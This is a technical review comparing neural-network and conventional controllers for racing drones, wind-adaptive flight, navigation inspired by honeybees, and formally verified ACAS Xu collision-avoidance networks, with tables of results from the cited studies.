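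Swift's network issued a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives, and an inner loop turned them into motor speeds. Both Swift and the Delft drone used networks trained by reinforcement learning. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on racing cars, cites Swift and a network that set superhuman lap times in the video game *Gran Turismo*. It concludes that reinforcement learning outperforms both expert humans and the best model predictive control when a vehicle is near its physical limits.

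Beating human pilots cannot support the second half of that conclusion, because humans fly from a video image, react slowly and steer with two joysticks. A conventional controller has none of these handicaps, so testing the claim requires flying one against the network.

### A better optimiser or a better objective

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network with two conventional methods based on model predictive control, on a track with seven gates. The network had two layers of 256 neurons and sent thrust and rotation rates to an inner control loop. The first conventional method, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then follows a timetable of where the drone should be at every moment. The second, contouring control, follows a path without a timetable and balances flying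 fast along the path against staying close to it.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested each from 50 starting positions in that model, then in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and finally on a real drone, whose position came from a motion-capture system. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Network |
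|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The conventional methods were faster when the model was accurate, but the network was far more reliable when the model was inaccurate. However, these conventional controllers flew with almost no spare thrust. An earlier team had flown trajectory tracking with an artificial limit on thrust and completed every flight, at 6.12 seconds a lap. Another team had an expert tune contouring control by hand and averaged 5.8 seconds. Anyone who needs every flight to finish might prefer 6.12 seconds with a 100% completion rate to the network's 5.35 seconds with 85%. On a more powerful drone, though, the network completed all 15 laps.

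Song and colleagues then tested whether the network had done better because reinforcement learning finds better solutions to the same problem. They trained a network to follow the timetable, using the same penalty as model predictive control. This network followed the timetable less closely than model predictive control did in both simulators. Both methods matched the best lap time in the simple simulator but failed in the realistic one.

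The other possibility was that the network had been trained towards a better goal. Song and colleagues trained two networks with the same algorithm and no domain randomization. They rewarded one for following the timetable and the other for making progress towards the next gate, a reward much like Delft's. In the realistic simulator, the network trained to follow the timetable failed, while the one trained to make progress passed every gate.

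Suppose a weak battery puts the drone 0.1 seconds behind schedule at 20 m/s. It is then 2 m behind its planned position. The schedule already requires full thrust, so the drone cannot catch up by accelerating harder, and the controller can reduce its penalty only by cutting a corner, which may send the drone into a gate. A controller that pursues progress has no schedule to keep, so it continues towards the gate from wherever the drone is.

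The results for the conventional controllers fit this explanation. The drone survived half of its real flights under contouring control, which also has no timetable, and none under trajectory tracking. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of objective matters more than the choice between learning and optimisation. Reinforcement learning still has a real advantage, because it can use the progress reward, which is neither smooth nor bowl-shaped. Standard solvers for model predictive control work best with penalties that are both, so engineers may not be able to simply give them the better objective.

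### Giving the conventional controller the same chances

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, suspected that many published comparisons had accidentally favoured the network. Researchers usually train the network for millions of steps on the same task they test it on. They often take the conventional controller from existing software, with gains set by hand while the drone hovered.

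They studied a geometric controller, a common conventional design for quadcopters. It calculates the acceleration that would bring the drone back to its path, turns this into a desired tilt, and uses a second loop to reach that tilt. Its first step is

acceleration = −K_p · (position error) − K_v · (velocity error) − gravity + planned acceleration

The last term, feedforward, comes from the path ahead. A drone flying a circle with a radius of 1 m at 2 radians per second must constantly accelerate towards the centre at 4 m/s². With feedforward, the formula supplies this acceleration directly. Without it, a position gain of 10 produces the same acceleration only when the position error reaches 40 cm. In several earlier comparisons, the conventional controller had only some of the feedforward terms or none. In one of these, the network did receive information about the path ahead.

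Kunapuli and colleagues optimised both controllers for the same reward, so they used a search program to choose the geometric controller's eight gains instead of setting them by hand. They trained or tuned both controllers on the same looping paths and gave both the next ten points of the path. They then removed these advantages one at a time and measured the position error over 1,000 simulated flights of a quadcopter with a fixed arm.

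| What the controller lacked | Geometric controller | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 cm | 12 cm |
| Automatic tuning (gains set by hand) | 17 cm | – |
| Practice on the looping paths (hovering only) | 15 cm | 17 cm |
| The path ahead | 32 cm | 41 cm |
| The path ahead, with an integral term instead | 35 cm | – |

Information about the path mattered most. When both controllers receive it, their errors differ by 2 cm. When only the network receives it, the network's error is 12 cm and the geometric controller's is 32 cm. When only the geometric controller receives it, its error is 14 cm and the network's is 41 cm. A researcher could therefore make either method look better, without changing its design, by giving the information to that controller alone.

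### Where each side won

The comparison of the two best controllers also depended on the vehicle.

| Vehicle | Controller | Reward (maximum 15) | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadcopter | Network | 14.20 | 11.9 cm | 16° |
| Plain quadcopter | Geometric | 13.45 | 15.8 cm | 28° |
| Quadcopter with arm | Network | 13.62 | 11.8 cm | 28° |
| Quadcopter with arm | Geometric | 13.79 | 13.6 cm | 23° |

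Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller does better on the reward and that this reverses earlier claims. Their figures support this conclusion only for the drone with an arm. On the plain quadcopter, the network did better on all three measures, with a position error a quarter smaller. The results show that earlier studies exaggerated the network's lead, but not that it has disappeared.

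These averages also combine how quickly each controller returned to the path with how closely it then followed it. Each flight began with the drone away from its path. The network returned to the path faster but then kept a small constant error. The geometric controller returned more slowly, but its error then shrank to almost nothing. The longer the test, the more the averages would favour the geometric controller.

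Catching a thrown ball requires only the fast return. When the ball took 0.79 seconds to arrive, a network caught 65% of the balls and the geometric controller caught 30%. At 1.09 seconds, the network caught all of them and the geometric controller caught 37%. At almost two seconds, both caught nearly every ball. The network's advantage is therefore large in abrupt manoeuvres and disappears in gentle ones, which fits its success in racing.

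### When the simulator leaves something out

The same study gives reason for caution about using controllers beyond their training data. Real motors take time to change speed and have a maximum speed. Kunapuli and colleagues trained or tuned each controller twice, once in a simulator without these effects and once in a simulator with them, then tested all four versions with the effects present.

| Simulator used for training or tuning | Network | Geometric controller |
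|---|---|---|
| Without motor delay and limits | 86 cm | 23 cm |
| With motor delay and limits | 16 cm | 18 cm |

The network trained without motor delay failed almost completely at its task, and its reward fell to 2.9 out of 15. Kunapuli and colleagues think it had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which the simplified motors could follow but realistic ones could not. The Delft team had seen the same behavior in the network that overheated its drone's motors. The geometric controller became less accurate but still worked.

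This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, whose network coped with an inaccurate model better than the conventional methods did, but the two studies tested different errors. Song's network had trained with variations in thrust and drag, and for the real flights its training also included the drone's measured delay. Its conventional rivals had planned to use all the available thrust. In Kunapuli's test, an important effect was missing from the network's training, and the geometric controller followed a path that left it more thrust in reserve.

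Varying a known quantity did much less harm. When Kunapuli and colleagues varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust by up to 20%, the network's position error stayed at about 12 cm and the geometric controller's at about 16 cm. Tuning the geometric controller for variations of up to 40% raised its error to 22 cm, probably because its eight gains cannot suit so many different drones. A network has far more parameters to adjust, so it benefits more from varied training, as long as the engineers know what to vary.

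All of these flights were simulated, and the simulator gave both controllers the drone's exact state. On a real drone, the state estimate contains errors and arrives late, so the ranking could change, particularly after the drone has settled, where the geometric controller's advantage is a few centimetres.

### Another team's planner in the same hall

The Abu Dhabi race offers a comparison of neural and conventional control on real drones without motion capture. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), which flew the same supplied drone with conventional control. The entry used neural networks to find the gates but not to fly the drone. Before the race, a planner calculated a fast path that kept the gates in the camera's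 view. Model predictive control followed the path, and a PID inner loop carried out its commands.

KAIST finished third in the main event with a top speed of 43 km/h, less than half that of the Delft drone. Learned control can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because almost everything else about the two systems differed too. KAIST processed 30 images a second, compared with Delft's 90. It tracked its position mainly by following visual features in the hall, a method that drifts, and used the gates to correct the drift. The KAIST team also prioritized reliability and quick development, and considered learned controllers hard to deploy in the time available.

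Model predictive control itself probably did not limit KAIST to 43 km/h. In Song's tests, where motion capture gave precise positions, it flew a real drone to within 4% of the network's lap time in the runs it completed. A team that is less sure of its drone's position has to fly more slowly with any controller. In the four-drone race, KAIST finished second, ahead of the faster Delft drone.

The table sets out what each of these comparisons held equal.

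| Condition | Song and colleagues | Kunapuli and colleagues | Delft and KAIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy of the position estimate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Objective | Only in a separate simulated test | Yes | No |
| Variations in training or tuning | No | Yes | No |
| Information about the course ahead | No | Yes | Not fully |
| Real flights | Yes | No | Yes |

No column has "yes" in every row. The missing experiment would test a carefully tuned conventional controller on the Delft drone, with the same position estimate and map, and as much tuning time as the team spent on its rewards and training ranges. Each controller should fly at several levels of caution, because a lap time means little without the share of flights that finish. The Delft laboratory MAVLab's page *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* lists the project's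 data and code among its publications, so another group could start from the same system.

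## Small networks for unfamiliar drones, winds and places

The racing networks and the liquid networks that flew to a red chair had fixed weights, so their success depended on how well training had prepared them for new conditions. In other systems, some part adjusts to those conditions. Neural-Fly changes 12 numbers in flight to match the wind. RAPTOR's weights stay fixed, but after training on many simulated drones, its memory can capture the properties of a new one. Bee-Nav trains a new network at each site.

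### A learned wind model inside a conventional controller

The integral term of a PID controller can cancel a steady wind, but it builds up slowly. A drone flying a figure of eight feels a force that changes at every turn, because the force depends on how the drone moves and tilts relative to the air. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, kept a conventional controller but replaced its integral term with a learned estimate of this force. The team, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), wrote the force as

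wind force ≈ φ(x) · a

Here *x* is a list of 11 numbers for the drone's velocity, orientation and rotor commands. The network φ turns them into four numbers, called a basis. It has hidden layers of 50, 60 and 50 neurons and about 6,900 parameters. Twelve coefficients, *a*, combine the four numbers into a force along each of three axes. After training, the network stays fixed and only the coefficients change in flight.

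To see why this helps, suppose that, in a simplified case, drag on the drone is −0.5 newtons for every metre per second of velocity. When the drone reverses from +2 m/s to −2 m/s, the force changes from −1 N to +1 N. A controller that estimates the force directly has to relearn it at every reversal, so its estimate always lags. If the basis is velocity, the coefficient stays at −0.5 and the estimate changes as soon as the velocity does.

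The team trained the network on 12 minutes of wind-tunnel flight, with two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have learned to identify each wind from the drone's tilt and memorised the matching force. To discourage this, the team trained a second network to predict the wind from the four basis numbers, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. This moves information about the particular wind from the basis to the coefficients.

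### How the coefficients follow the wind

The controller adds up the force that a known model of the drone requires, a correction for tracking error, and the opposite of the estimated wind force. It updates its coefficient estimates â with this adaptation law:

dâ/dt = −λ·â − P·φᵀ·R⁻¹·(φ·â − y) + P·φᵀ·s

The first term slowly pulls the coefficients towards zero, which stops them from drifting when the flight provides no information about them. The middle term compares the predicted wind force φ·â with *y*, the force that the known model doesn't account for, calculated from the measured acceleration. The last term uses *s*, which combines the errors in velocity and position, so the estimate also changes when the drone strays from its path. *R* represents the measurement noise. *P* sets how fast each coefficient changes, and a second equation increases it when the estimate is uncertain.

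Suppose there is a single coefficient, with φ = 1, R = 1, P = 2 and λ = 0.1. The estimate is 1 N and the measured force is 3 N. The estimate rises at 3.9 N per second if the drone is exactly on its path, and at 4.9 N per second if it is drifting downwind with s = 0.5. Once the drone is back on its path, the estimate settles at about 2.9 N, slightly below the measured force because of the pull towards zero.

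### Tracking errors in the wind tunnel

O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg drone around a figure of eight 2.5 m wide, at 6.28 seconds a lap. They compared their method, Neural-Fly, with three other controllers: a nonlinear controller with an ordinary integral term, incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) and L1 adaptive control. The last two estimate the unexplained force directly and quickly. They also flew two variants of Neural-Fly, one with a constant in place of the learned basis and one with a basis trained on flights of a smaller drone. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres over six laps.

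| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly, constant basis | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, other drone's basis | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

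Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind. On average, its error was 66% smaller than the nonlinear controller's, 42% smaller than L1's and 35% smaller than INDI's. The constant-basis variant uses the same adaptation law without the learned network, so comparing the two shows how much the network helps. The network cut the error by 22% to 43%, with the largest cut in the varying wind, although it had trained only in steady winds.

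Using the basis learned on the other drone increased tracking error by about a centimetre at most. That drone weighed a little over half as much as the test drone and was 52 cm wide instead of 85 cm, so the learned description of the air worked well on a different airframe.

The comparison with INDI depends on the hardware. All the controllers ran at 50 updates a second on a small onboard computer, above a standard autopilot that kept the drone level. An earlier INDI system ran at 500 updates a second and measured rotor speeds with optical sensors, which reduces the lag that hurts INDI's performance. The results therefore favour Neural-Fly on ordinary hardware but don't show that it would beat INDI on the earlier system's equipment.

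In further demonstrations, the drone flew through gates 110 cm wide in a wind of 3.1 m/s. Outdoors, using satellite positioning in winds of up to about 17 km/h, its mean error was 7.5 cm.

### A thousand teachers for one student

Neural-Fly still needs a conventional controller and a model of the drone. In more recent work, the controlling network itself adapts. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes an earlier network of this kind that adapted to two fairly similar quadrotors. That network had 114,872 parameters and relied on another controller to set its target thrust and rotation rates. RAPTOR's own network has 2,084 parameters, sends commands straight to the motors, and flew ten real quadrotors without retraining.

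They first generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors that differed in mass, size, inertia, thrust and motor delay, keeping the combinations physically plausible. They then trained a teacher network for each one by reinforcement learning. The teachers have more than three times as many parameters as the final network and receive information that a real drone usually lacks, such as the true motor speeds and the force of the wind. All 1,000 training runs produced a usable teacher and together took about 34 hours on one laptop.

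A single student network then learned to imitate all the teachers:

1. The student flies each simulated drone ten times, without being told which drone it is. (In the first ten rounds, the teachers do the flying.)
2. For every moment of these flights, the drone's own teacher supplies the motor commands it would have given.
3. Training adjusts the student to reduce the squared difference between its commands and the teacher's.
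4. The student discards the old flights and starts again, for 1,000 rounds in total.

This resembles DAgger, except that DAgger keeps all the earlier data. The imitation stage took 1.9 hours. Training one recurrent network by reinforcement learning without teachers had shown no sign of working.

The student needs memory because its teachers can give different commands for the same state. A drone whose maximum thrust is twice its weight hovers at half thrust, while one whose maximum thrust is four times its weight hovers at a quarter. The two may look identical when the controller is switched on. If the student commands a thrust halfway between, the first drone sinks and the second climbs, and the student can use this motion to identify which kind it is flying. Its memory is a gated recurrent layer with 16 values, which receives the drone's position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and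 previous motor commands.

### What the memory contains

Eschmann and colleagues tested whether the memory holds information about the drone by fitting a linear formula that predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 values. They used 100 new simulated flights for each of the 1,000 drones and held back a fifth of the data for testing. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the ratio, and its typical error was about 0.22, compared with about 0.96 for always guessing the average. In an example flight, the estimate quickly reached the right range and then kept improving.

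This is good evidence that the network's memory contains the thrust-to-weight ratio, but a simpler mechanism could also put it there. The integral term of a PID height controller settles at whatever extra thrust the drone needs to hover, so an engineer could read the ratio from that term too. The network may have learned something closer to an integral term than to a general model of the drone. Copying the memory from a weak drone's flight into a strong drone's flight and watching how the commands change would show more directly how the network uses the ratio.

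### Ten real quadrotors

The real drones weighed from 32 g to 2.4 kg and measured from 65 to 500 mm between motors. They used four kinds of flight controller. One drone had a flexible frame, although every simulated drone was rigid. On a figure of eight flown in 5.5 seconds, the tracking error averaged 20 cm and ranged from 17 to 29 cm. On the Crazyflie, a 35 g research drone, the general network's error was 19 cm, slightly more than the 17 cm of a network trained specifically for that drone and less than the 23 and 25 cm of two other dedicated networks.

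Eschmann and colleagues also disturbed the drones in several ways:

- They struck a hovering drone from below so hard that it tilted by more than 90°. It lost height but recovered.
- They rested a tool on a flying drone, and it returned to its original height despite the added weight.
- They replaced one, two and then three of a drone's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones. All the simulated drones had four identical propellers, but the real drone stayed stable and could still follow a path.
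- They accelerated a drone to 4.5 m/s by hand and switched the network on in mid-air with an empty memory. Simulated flights had started at up to 1 m/s.
- They flew outdoors in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts of up to 10 m/s, and hung up to 1.2 kg of water bottles on the drone. With the full load it could hover, and with half of it the drone could follow a path.

The network was trained on five-second flights, but it flew for several minutes at a time, until the battery ran out, with no noticeable loss of performance.

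The real drones varied widely, but mostly within the range covered by the simulation. Training included thrust-to-weight ratios up to 5, and the four real drones with published ratios range from 1.75 to 3.9. The tracking errors come from five consecutive laps, so they show how closely a flight repeats itself but not how often flights end in a crash. The network receives estimates of the drone's state instead of camera images, so new scenery can affect it only through errors in those estimates.

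### Learning the way home

Finding the way back can be harder for a small drone in a new place than staying in the air. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a TU Delft system for returning to a starting point without satellite positioning or a map.

The drone measures its speed from how the ground appears to move beneath a downward-facing sensor, and its turns with a gyroscope. It adds up these movements to estimate the direction and distance home, a method called path integration. Errors also add up, and in the team's model of its drone, the heading drifts by about 5° in 100 seconds.

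A honeybee faces the same problem and makes short flights around its hive before it sets off. In Bee-Nav, the drone likewise flies loops around its home, takes panoramic images, and labels each with the home vector from path integration, which is still fairly accurate after such a short flight. If the drone estimates that it is 3 m north of home and facing east, it labels the image with a vector pointing 3 m to its right. A convolutional network then learns to predict the vector from the image.

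Each panorama covers all directions, so the software can shift it sideways to imitate another heading and rotate the label to match. With 360 headings and two colour versions, 36 images become 25,920 training examples.

After a longer trip, the drone uses path integration to fly straight to where it estimates home to be. It then takes an image, turns in the direction the network predicts, and moves forward by 0.13 times the predicted distance plus 0.1 m. At 5 m from home, this step is 0.75 m. The drone repeats this process, taking shorter steps as it gets closer, so errors in single predictions matter less.

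The smaller of the two networks has 868 parameters and occupies 3.4 kB, while the larger has 10,820 parameters and occupies 42.3 kB. Unlike the count of 19 neurons for the car, these figures include all the image-processing layers, but they leave out path integration and the autopilot. The networks' computing needs are not as small as their memory needs, because each panorama contains more than a million numbers.

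As Scientific American describes, the drone can learn with its onboard network in mid-air, and Ou and colleagues tested this in a small arena. For all the longer trips, they trained the network on a laptop after the learning flight because this gave the most accurate predictions.

### How often the drone got home

In the 10 by 10 m arena, the drone reached home in all 48 flights, eight for each combination of the two networks and three training methods. The full system, with an outward trip and a return by path integration, then succeeded in all 17 flights of 30 to 110 m in two indoor halls and on a tennis court. However, 17 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 15%.

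The longest flights covered 200 to 600 m over a large open field, and seven of ten succeeded. The drone got home in four of five flights on days with little wind and in two of four in strong wind. These are too few flights to measure the effect of wind, but wind could plausibly cause failures because the drone had to lean by up to 30° against it, which tilted the camera and distorted the panorama. The software corrected for this only partly. Ou and colleagues also blame glare from the sun.

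New Atlas' *Honeybees inspire a super-efficient navigation system for drones* and MAVLab's *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate* both highlight a flight along a path more than 600 m long. The drone's return was almost straight and about 150 m long, so it probably turned back only about 150 m from its starting point.

The definition of success also made the task easier. The home location was not marked, so the drone could not recognise that it had arrived, and the experimenters stopped the flight when it came within 0.5 m of home. A working system would still have to recognise a charging station and land on it.

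### What each system relies on

| | Neural-Fly | RAPTOR | Bee-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 6,900 | 2,084 | 868 or 10,820 |
| What changes after training | 12 coefficients | 16 memory values | Nothing until the next learning flight |
| What has to be true | The learned basis can represent the disturbance | The new drone behaves like one in the simulated range | A learning flight is possible, and the drone returns to a place that still looks familiar |

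The clearest test of RAPTOR on a drone outside its training range took place in a second simulator, where the network flew a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, more than twice the training limit. It stayed stable and followed fast paths, but with a large height error. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the same drone's ratio to 5, it tracked very well. Because they changed only the available thrust, this is much stronger evidence that the high ratio caused the error than a comparison between two different drones would be.

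Some otherwise ordinary real drones bobbed slowly up and down, apparently because their velocity readings came from an external camera system and arrived late. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. At full thrust, a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 4 would gain about 0.6 m/s in 20 milliseconds if its motors responded instantly. If readings arrive 20 milliseconds late, the network still receives a reading of no movement, just as it would if the motors were much weaker. Training on a thousand drones with varied mass and thrust did not prepare the network for an effect that the simulator left out. Kunapuli and colleagues found the same with motor delay.

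Neural-Fly comes with a mathematical guarantee that covers imperfect learning. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁·d + C₂·ε + C₃·(λ·|a| + |da/dt|)

Here *d* is the largest force that the basis cannot represent, ε is the measurement noise, and the last term grows with how fast the wind changes. The three constants depend on the drone and the controller's settings. A poorly fitting basis therefore increases the error in proportion to *d*, but does not by itself make the drone unstable.

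The wind tunnel results are consistent with this. Neural-Fly's error was 54% smaller than INDI's in calm air, but only 14% smaller at 12.1 m/s, twice the fastest wind in training.

The proof also assumes the drone can produce the force the controller commands. In a strong enough gust the motors reach their limit, and O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near that limit needs more research. Other disturbances may not fit the basis at all. For example, a load swinging on a cable pulls the drone in a direction that depends on the load's position, which is not among the network's 11 inputs. The coefficients would have to keep changing to track the force, as they do with a constant basis.

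Bee-Nav can fail even after a successful learning flight if path integration drifts too far. In a simulated search flight with the real drone's level of drift, the learned area had to cover 3.84% of the total flight area to catch 99% of the returns. Its radius would then be about a fifth of the flight area's, or roughly 30 m for a drone that ranges 150 m from home. On the open field, the drone learned an area with a radius of about 10 m, so it had to drift less than in the worst simulated cases or find its way from outside the learned area. In simulated forests, drones sometimes found their way from up to 2.5 times the learned radius, but some got stuck near trees that blocked their view. A compass would reduce the required learned area to about 0.24% of the flight area.

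The place also has to look distinctive. On the open field, the 3.4 kB network was not accurate enough, so the team used the larger one and laid a pole and two other large objects on the ground as landmarks. Ou and colleagues expect that no network of any size would work well in a long corridor where many places look alike.

The three systems also differ in how easily an engineer could detect conditions they can't handle. In a featureless corridor, Bee-Nav's network would have a high training error, so the drone could be programmed not to leave. That check cannot detect glare or the removal of a landmark after take-off, and Ou and colleagues suggest that future networks should also estimate their own uncertainty. Neural-Fly already calculates the gap between predicted and measured force at every step, and a gap that stays large would suggest that the basis does not fit. RAPTOR's network outputs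 only four motor commands, so a warning would need a separate program, such as one that checks whether any drone in the training range could have moved as this one did.

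## Networks for aircraft collision avoidance and taxiing, and what formal proof found

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a chosen range, while test drives and flights sample only some of the conditions a controller may meet. Such proofs are usually easier for small networks than for large ones. Researchers have tried them most thoroughly on networks that tell an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. These networks use no camera images, memory or liquid neurons, so they should be much easier to prove safe than the liquid car and drone controllers.

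### Two gigabytes of advice

A collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection between two aircraft and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, a family of such systems that regulators have accepted as an international standard. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, but the networks discussed here handle only turns.

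ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table that its designers calculated in advance with dynamic programming. The table scores each possible advisory in each situation by its expected consequences. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or weak right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or strong right turn at 3° per second.

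In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) worked with a table that held five scores for each of 120 million situations. The table took up more than 2 GB, even after engineers had cut it to 1/180 of its original size. Older computers already certified for use in aircraft would need a version under about 120 MB.

The team trained a network to imitate the table. A single network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical timings and five previous advisories. Only one of them runs at a time. In the version that other researchers have studied, each network has 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs, so the number of weights is

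5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000

Including offsets, each network has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 networks together fit in about 2.4 MB. Julian and colleagues instead report 45 neurons per layer and about 11,000 parameters. By either count, the networks take up roughly a thousandth of the table's memory.

In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the table led to a near mid-air collision in 1.47 of every 10,000. The first set of small networks did worse, at 1.85. The team found sudden jumps in the table's scores, which networks imitate poorly. They moved the penalty that caused these jumps from the training data to the networks' outputs. After a further change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, about the same as the table's.

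The networks remain a research proposal. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes them as an alternative to the controller developed by the standards organisation RTCA. The certified ACAS Xu system uses lookup tables (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*), so a fault in the networks is not a fault in that system.

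Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advice in 92–99% of the situations where the tables advise "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where they advise a turn. An overall average would hide this weakness if most situations call for no turn. Part of the mismatch may come from the tables, because Boniol's contain about 450 million situations, nearly four times as many as the table Julian and colleagues describe.

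### How to check every input

The hidden neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. This makes exact proofs possible, as a network with two hidden neurons shows. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.2. Each neuron can reach 1, so a check that treats them separately can guarantee only that the output stays below 2. Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer:

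| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, at most 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x, at most 1 |
| On | On | None | – |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 |

Within each case, the network is a linear formula. The output is at most 1 in every case, which proves the property for all infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9 instead, x = 0.95 in the first case would be a counterexample.

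The method becomes impractical for larger networks because every added neuron doubles the number of cases. One ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids examining most of them. The solver searches for an input that breaks the property, and treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate unknowns that may temporarily be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times.

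The solver also tracks the range of each value. In the example above, if *x* could only lie between 0.2 and 1, the second neuron would always be off, so no split would be needed. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. The worst case is still exponential. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is always fast on such problems.

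### Ten properties and their proofs

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table gives the total computing time for the queries that finished.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low is good) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
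| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: advise a turn | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
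| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder after strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The team treated only the failure of property 8 as a real fault. The solver found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

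The solver also proved that small input changes cannot alter the advisory near certain points. For one such point, it proved that no input change of up to 0.025 alters the advisory, but it found a change of no more than 0.05 that does. This proof is stronger evidence than the noise tests on liquid networks, which tried only a sample of disturbances, but it covers only inputs near that point.

The proofs could be wrong because the solver used ordinary computer arithmetic, which is fast but rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and restarted from the original equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that these steps don't guarantee a correct result.

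These networks have since become a standard test for verification tools. The benchmarks in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included all ten properties and 45 networks. Eight teams took part the next year, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The latest contest compared how fast the tools are and how well they handle larger problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

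Entrants receive each network in one standard format and the property to be checked in another. As in Katz's tests, the basic question is whether an allowed input can produce a forbidden output. A tool can check a property of a vehicle's motion only if someone first includes the equations of motion in the problem.

### A turn less than a second before impact

Property 3 requires a network to advise a turn when an intruder is 457 to 549 m ahead and flying almost straight towards the aircraft. All 42 networks do so, but the turn comes too late to prevent a near mid-air collision, which for these networks usually means any approach within 152 m without vertical separation. The aircraft flies at 299 m/s or more and the intruder at 293 m/s or more, so they will meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 7 m sideways.

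The property was a reasonable check of the network's consistency, but safety depends on all the advice given over the preceding minute. A safety proof therefore has to cover the closed loop, including the switches between the 45 networks.

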